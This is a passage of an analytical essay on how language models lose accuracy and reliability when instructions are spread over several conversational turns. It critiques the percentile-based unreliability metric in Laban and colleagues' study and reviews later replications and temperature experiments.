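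A forecast of a product's performance should include variation in users' wording, because real users vary too. However, GPT-4o-mini, as the simulated user, may vary in different ways from people. It was told to be terse and reveal only what was on its list, so it wouldn't normally object when the model made a wrong assumption. A real person might object, or might get frustrated and leave. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than their simulations, but they could go better because real users can correct the model.

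### What the unreliability score measures

Unreliability is hard to interpret when each answer is simply right (100) or wrong (0). Most software estimates percentiles by sorting the scores and interpolating between neighbours. With ten runs, the 90th percentile lies one-tenth of the way from the ninth score to the tenth, and the 10th percentile lies nine-tenths of the way from the first to the second. This gives very few possible values:

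| Correct runs out of ten | 90th percentile | 10th percentile | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 to 8 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 9 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Laban and colleagues don't name their percentile rule in their definition, but their temperature results are strong evidence that they used one that interpolates. With 20 runs, this rule gives an instruction an unreliability of 100 for 3 to 17 successes, 10 for 2 or 18, and 0 otherwise. An average over 40 instructions must then be a multiple of 0.25, and every value in the temperature table matches such a multiple after rounding. For example, one instruction at 100, one at 10 and 38 at 0 would average 2.75, which rounds to the table's 2.8. A rule without interpolation would give only multiples of 2.5.

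The table can therefore be read as a rough count of instructions with mixed results. GPT-4o's fall from 17.8 to 2.8 means about seven of the 40 instructions had mixed results at T = 1 and about one at T = 0. In conversations, the number fell from about 16 to about 12.

The rule also means that unreliability rises when a model simply succeeds less often. Suppose a model has the same success probability q on every instruction and attempts each one ten times. The expected values are:

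| Success probability q | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 96 |
| 0.4 | 96 | 96 |
| 0.2 | 65 | 65 |

If the probability of success, q, falls from 0.9 to 0.6 everywhere, unreliability triples but aptitude doesn't change. Aptitude barely falls until q is quite low, because two successes in ten are enough for an aptitude of 100. The model has only become less likely to succeed, but by Laban and colleagues' interpretation, it has kept its ability and lost only its reliability.

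Lower average success doesn't always have this effect. If a model always succeeded on six instructions and always failed on the other four, its average would be 60% and its unreliability zero. Laban and colleagues use this case to show that the same average can come with very different spreads. (In another of their cases, five of ten instructions have mixed results, which gives an unreliability of 50, but the paper prints 60.)

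Their results for weak models suggest how much of the rise comes from lower success alone. The average scores here cover all six tasks:

| Model and format | Average score | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original instruction | 43 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1, conversation | 49 | 47 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, original instruction | 55 | 29 |

Llama-3.1-8B was as unreliable with a single message as GPT-4.1 was in conversation, and their average scores were similar. Claude 3 Haiku was much more reliable, with a slightly higher average. Conversations may therefore add some unreliability beyond what lower scores produce, but the 39% drop in average score probably accounts for much of the 112% increase in unreliability.

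The 39% drop is still valid because it doesn't depend on percentiles. The finding that many instructions get mixed results is also still valid, so a user whose conversation has gone badly may well succeed by starting again. The claim that models keep most of their ability in conversations has much weaker support.

This weakness also means that the temperature experiment can miss real improvements in conversations. If a lower temperature raised an instruction's successes from 10 of 20 to 17 of 20, the variance q(1 − q) would fall from 0.25 to 0.13, but unreliability would stay at 100. On single messages, where most instructions are already near 0 or 20 successes, small changes are more likely to cross a threshold. Averaging q(1 − q) over the instructions would avoid this problem and require no new runs.

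### When later information doesn't change the answer

Laban and colleagues found no loss on a seventh task, translating ten sentences from German into English. In the conversation format, the user added two sentences per turn, and the model translated everything it had received so far. They measured quality with BLEU, which compares the wording with a reference translation:

| Model | Whole text at once | All pieces in one message | Two sentences per turn |
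|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.7 | 43.4 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.9 | 38.5 | 40.9 |

New sentences leave the earlier translations valid, so the model can keep them and add to them. But in the snowball problem, the final message changes the whole answer. This suggests that the loss comes from having to revise earlier output, and that several turns alone don't cause it. The test used only 30 documents, and BLEU may miss errors that span several sentences, such as inconsistent pronouns.

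### Restating earlier information

If a model loses track of what the user said, repeating it should help. Laban and colleagues tried two ways of repeating it on the four right-or-wrong tasks. In one, the user repeated all the earlier pieces in every message. In the other, the user added a final message, telling the model that its previous answers were wrong and listing every piece again.

| Format | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
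|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Conversation | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Conversation, pieces repeated every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Conversation, pieces listed at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating the pieces every turn closed 31% of the gap to the original instruction for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. The paper gives a range of 15–20%, which fits only GPT-4o. Listing the pieces in a final turn closed about half the gap, but part of that gain may come from the extra attempt, since a conversation is scored by its best answer and another turn can raise the score but never lower it. Software also can't normally know which turn will be the last.

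The final list gave the model the same information in one message as the control did, and the model could also draw on its earlier attempts, yet it scored 14 to 18 points lower than in the control. The main difference was the conversation before the list, which included the model's own wrong answers. This fits the evidence that models build on their earlier mistakes, because repeating the user's words leaves those mistakes in the conversation.

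Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to gather everything they have told it, and then to paste the result into a new conversation. Warning the model that instructions might be incomplete and spread over several turns raised scores by only about 1%.

In *SeDT*, Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026) added labels to the conversation history marking which user messages mattered most for the final answer. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B on three of the original tasks, with five runs per instruction at T = 1. Scores rose in all nine combinations of model and task, and unreliability fell in seven. The models received the labelled history at the final turn, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the messages again rather than from the labels.

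### Replications with newer models

Other groups have found similar losses with split instructions. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), untrained models lost at least 31% of their score, and a method in which models train themselves recovered 75–100% of the gap.

Handa and Azad's study, from September 2026, is the most informative about reliability. They split 750 questions that each require several facts, such as who wrote the novel behind a particular film, and tested ten models in 1.5 million conversations. In most tests, software searched a document collection at every turn and gave the model the passages it found, a method called retrieval. They ran each question five times per setting and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct answer. Each cell gives the result for the original question, then for the conversation:

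| Model | Average score | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 57.4 → 52.0 | 63.0 → 60.1 | 11.4 → 16.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52.4 → 49.3 | 58.8 → 59.1 | 12.6 → 19.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.4 → 44.0 | 56.2 → 54.3 | 13.5 → 20.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 44.3 → 43.6 | 48.1 → 51.2 | 7.6 → 15.0 |
| All ten models, no retrieval | 23.0 → 19.0 | 31.7 → 27.7 | 16.5 → 16.3 |

With retrieval, average scores fell by 11.7% across the ten models, and unreliability rose from 13.4 to 19.7, an increase of 47%. Both changes are much smaller than in the original study, but the tasks, scoring and number of runs were all different, so the smaller changes don't show that newer models handle conversations better.

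Gemma's results are the best evidence that conversations can increase the spread on their own. Its unreliability nearly doubled because its best runs improved and its worst runs got worse. Its average hardly changed, so a fall in average success can't explain the increase. The extra attempts in a conversation may explain the better runs, since only the best answer counts.

Without retrieval, average scores fell by 17% but unreliability stayed the same, as expected from the percentile rule when scores are already low. A model that rarely succeeds can do worse without its results varying more, so the same kind of loss looks like falling reliability in a strong model and falling ability in a weak one.

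In the control, which gave all the clues in one message, rewording the question as a list of clues lowered scores by an average of 5.8 points across the seven search methods. Spreading the clues over several turns then raised them by 0.6. The average loss with retrieval therefore came from the wording, which changed what the software found. The unreliability figures compare conversations with the original question, so some of the increase in unreliability may also come from the wording.

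Restating the clues worked much better for some search methods than it had in the original study. Handa and Azad tested this with three models, using only the user's latest message as the search query. Three methods first have a language model extract names or keywords from the query. A final message listing all the clues recovered 92–123% of the loss with these methods, but only 7–39% with methods that search on the wording itself.

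### Temperature in agents and games

Handa and Azad used a temperature of 1 for every model except Qwen3.6-27B, which ran at 0.7, and Setti and colleagues used 1 throughout. Neither study shows what a lower temperature would do. Researchers also can't repeat the original temperature experiment on many newer models, which reject or ignore the setting.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), the largest recent test of temperature zero in long interactions, collected 60,000 attempts at agent tasks, with ten runs of each of six configurations in two agent programs. Scores varied between runs even at temperature zero, and the variation was never smaller than at the higher temperature. With Qwen3-32B in one of the programs, the variation rose from 0.7% at T = 0.6 to 1.2% at T = 0. That increase could easily be chance, because an estimate of spread from ten runs is imprecise. The absence of any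 reduction across the configurations is more convincing, and it agrees with the results for reasoning strategies in ReasonBENCH.

As in the conversation experiment, what an agent does changes what the model reads next. But an agent gets its responses from software, which often returns the same output for the same action. The persistent spread in agents therefore suggests that small differences can grow without random variation in a user's wording.

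In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), models talked to one another at five temperatures from 0 to 2. The variety of ideas in their conversations didn't rise steadily with temperature, and separate runs still differed at T = 0. The runs started from different conditions, and the conversations preserved or amplified those differences. The experiment measured variety, not correctness, so it supports the account of how early differences spread but doesn't show how they affect scores.

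A low temperature can also make an interaction fail in a consistent way. *GPTNT* (2026) tests pairs of models on a video game in which players cooperate to defuse a bomb. In preliminary trials at temperatures of 0.3 or below, models got stuck repeating the same unproductive thoughts and actions, so the benchmark uses 0.6 for every model. The paper gives no failure rates for those trials, but the behaviour resembles the loops that greedy decoding causes in long answers. In a game, a repeated action may produce the same response from the software, which could make the model even less likely to try something else.
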